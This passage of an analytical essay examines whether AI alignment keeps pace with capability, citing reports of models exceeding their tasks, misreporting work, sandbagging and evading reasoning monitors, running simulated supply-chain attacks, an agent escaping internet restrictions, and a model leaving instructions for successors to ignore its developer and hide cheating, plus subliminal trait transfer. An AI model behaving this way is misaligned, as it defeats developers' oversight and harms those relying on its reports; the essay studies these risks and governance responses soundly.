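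Rules can conflict, and even a single rule such as "never harm a human" gives no guidance if every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm think ideal preference theories are the most promising approach. On these theories, the machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. This avoids some bad outcomes, but somebody still has to decide what counts as better reasoning, and well-informed people might go on disagreeing.

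Unlike the genie, which takes everything literally, a language model usually understands that a request to make people happy isn't a request to drug them. Developers also shape a model's aims by rewarding good behaviour instead of writing the aims down as a formula, so the difficulty now is that people and automatic checks may fail to tell good behaviour from bad.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent fails at a task and can either admit it or claim to have succeeded. Admitting the failure earns 0. A false claim earns 1 if the checker accepts it and costs a penalty p if the checker catches it. If the checker catches a share d of false claims, lying pays on average whenever:

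1 − d > d × p

With a checker that catches 80% of false claims, any penalty above 0.25 makes honesty the better policy. If it catches 50%, the penalty has to exceed 1, and if it catches only 20%, 4. Training can therefore teach dishonesty even if the developers value honesty and the model understands what they want. The same training rules may start to favour lying as models get better at hiding their mistakes.

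### Evidence from recent models

Companies measure ethical capability only indirectly, through tests of alignment, which is roughly how far a system behaves as its developers and users intend. A well-aligned model could still do wrong if its developers wanted it to, but alignment tests cover honesty, restraint and refusing harmful requests, which make up much of ordinary ethical behaviour.

OpenAI's models have not become steadily more or less aligned. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 had, so a more capable model was less aligned. But OpenAI judged the successor, GPT-6 Astra, to be better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour for Astra as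 for Sol.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Such models write out their reasoning before they act, and other programs check it for signs of trouble. Astra can control this text better than Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text.

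The two findings are hard to separate. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitors catch 80, while Astra misbehaves in 80 tasks and the monitors catch 40. The number of flags halves, but misbehaviour falls by only a fifth. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats some of the apparently better behaviour as a warning sign. This seems too suspicious as a general rule, since no result could then count in a model's favour. But it's fair to give less weight to any improvement measured by monitors that the model can evade.

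An outside test gave a worse impression. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, and the institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

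These figures may reflect Astra's greater ability rather than worse aims. To succeed, a model has to attempt an attack and be able to complete it. If both models made the attempt in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the totals would be about the same as in the test. On this reading, the aims stayed as bad as before while the ability to act on them grew, which is the situation described in the argument for concern.

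In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking. This may be because it had become less "lazy", which Mint explains as less likely to give up when a task got difficult. OpenAI found that it had to trade persistence against staying within limits. A more persistent agent is more useful, but it is also more likely to look for a way around a deliberate restriction.

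GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for self-improvement in November, was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but about equally aligned. OpenAI reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, it performed about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz sees level scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind, because he expects alignment to get harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve.

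Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Perhaps they had worked out that the test cases weren't real and nothing was at stake. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models even if the absolute rates are wrong.

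There is also evidence that AI can help close the gap. Anthropic's automated researchers have mitigated ten alignment failures, and Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 result in which AI systems working alone found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. If alignment research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, ethical capability need not fall behind. However, repairing failures is probably easier to automate than discovering them, because researchers can clearly measure success only when they know what the failure is.

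Ethical capability improved with one of OpenAI's models, got worse with two and barely changed with another, while ability generally rose. This record doesn't show that ethical capability always lags, but it is good evidence that the two don't automatically rise together. However, it all concerns one company over a few months, and most of it comes from the company itself.

### How faults could pass to a successor

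An AI system that helps build its successor can pass on a fault through the training data it writes, the code it edits or the tests it runs. In the system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI lists generating unsuitable training data and introducing weaknesses into research software among the dangers. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that such work could compromise the safety measures for later models if it passes review. Chan and colleagues describe this as a misaligned system "poisoning" the development of its successors.

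A language model can pass a trait to another model through data that shows no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists came to favour owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect appeared when the two models had the same starting weights but mostly not when their starting weights differed, so it is a bigger worry for a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights than for one that starts from random weights.

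The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026, including one in which models inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. In another, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and hide cheating, including the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments." OpenAI warned that the cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

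Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design a much better one, because the new machine would replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself by growing larger instead. Such refusals might slow a chain of machines that designed their successors without human involvement, but they offer little protection at present because companies decide when to train the next model.

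A model may pass a fault on to its successor, but this is far from certain, because developers can correct faults in each new model. Suppose the checks on each generation have a 90% chance of catching a certain fault, independent of the other checks. The chance that the fault survives five generations is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if developers use the same type of check every time, and it misses only faults that it can't detect, a fault that gets through once will get through every time, and the chance stays at 10%. Independence therefore matters as much as accuracy, and a company makes its checks less independent whenever it lets a model write the tests for its successor.

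### What the concern would justify

The premises seem sound in modest forms. They justify concern in proportion to what a system has achieved. A coding agent that improves its scaffold over a weekend needs little more than ordinary care. A system that does most of the research on its successor, has access to a company's training code and is hard to monitor is much more worrying, even if it never starts an intelligence explosion.

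The pace matters because AI may not speed up safety work and ability equally. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away at the present pace and its safeguards will take 18 months, leaving six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of ability growth but doesn't speed up the safeguards, the ability arrives after 12 months, six months before the safeguards. If AI also makes the safety work 1.5 times as fast, both arrive after 12 months. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect some safeguards to speed up less. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

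Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to prepare in three ways. The first is to make AI research more visible, because much of it could become automated without outsiders knowing. Governments could require companies to report how much of the research AI does, how fast models are improving, how people oversee the systems and what has gone wrong. They could also place independent inspectors inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations.

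Governments would also need ways to steer the process. Chan and colleagues suggest making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Some evaluations might have to run on computers with no outside connection. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular research workloads, and countries could share incident reports and develop ways to verify compliance with agreements. Finally, society has to prepare for harms it can't prevent, with emergency plans, better medical defences against biological attacks, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI. Those limits address the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, which obedient systems would make worse.

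In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Standard reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development, and that President Trump dismissed warnings of an existential threat.

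One objection to slowing down is that delay also harms people. If AI would bring a cure for a disease forward by five years, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of people the cure would have saved in that year. Chan and colleagues accept that policymakers have to weigh these deaths. Whether a pause is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk, and a pause in which nobody does safety work reduces it very little.

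Competition is a more serious obstacle, and it was the reason for Good's pessimism in 1998. If only the careful companies slow down, the careless ones take the lead. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker argument against an agreement that everyone can verify. A single company can clearly pause for a short time. Mint reports that after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. It still launched GPT-6.2 less than two months later. Monitoring had flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, which would be a long time if the system were much faster or more capable.

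Zuckerberg thinks AI companies already have enough incentive to build safely. OpenAI shelved a planned product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't meet the company's own standard, which supports his view to some extent. But customers mostly notice faults in the products they use, so a company has less commercial reason to worry about a model it keeps for internal research, or about harm to people who aren't its customers.

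The power to slow AI development can be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly written rules to hold back every company except a favoured one. This objection, like those about delay and competition, applies much less to reporting and inspection. These need not slow anyone down, and they would give governments better evidence about whether a slowdown is necessary.
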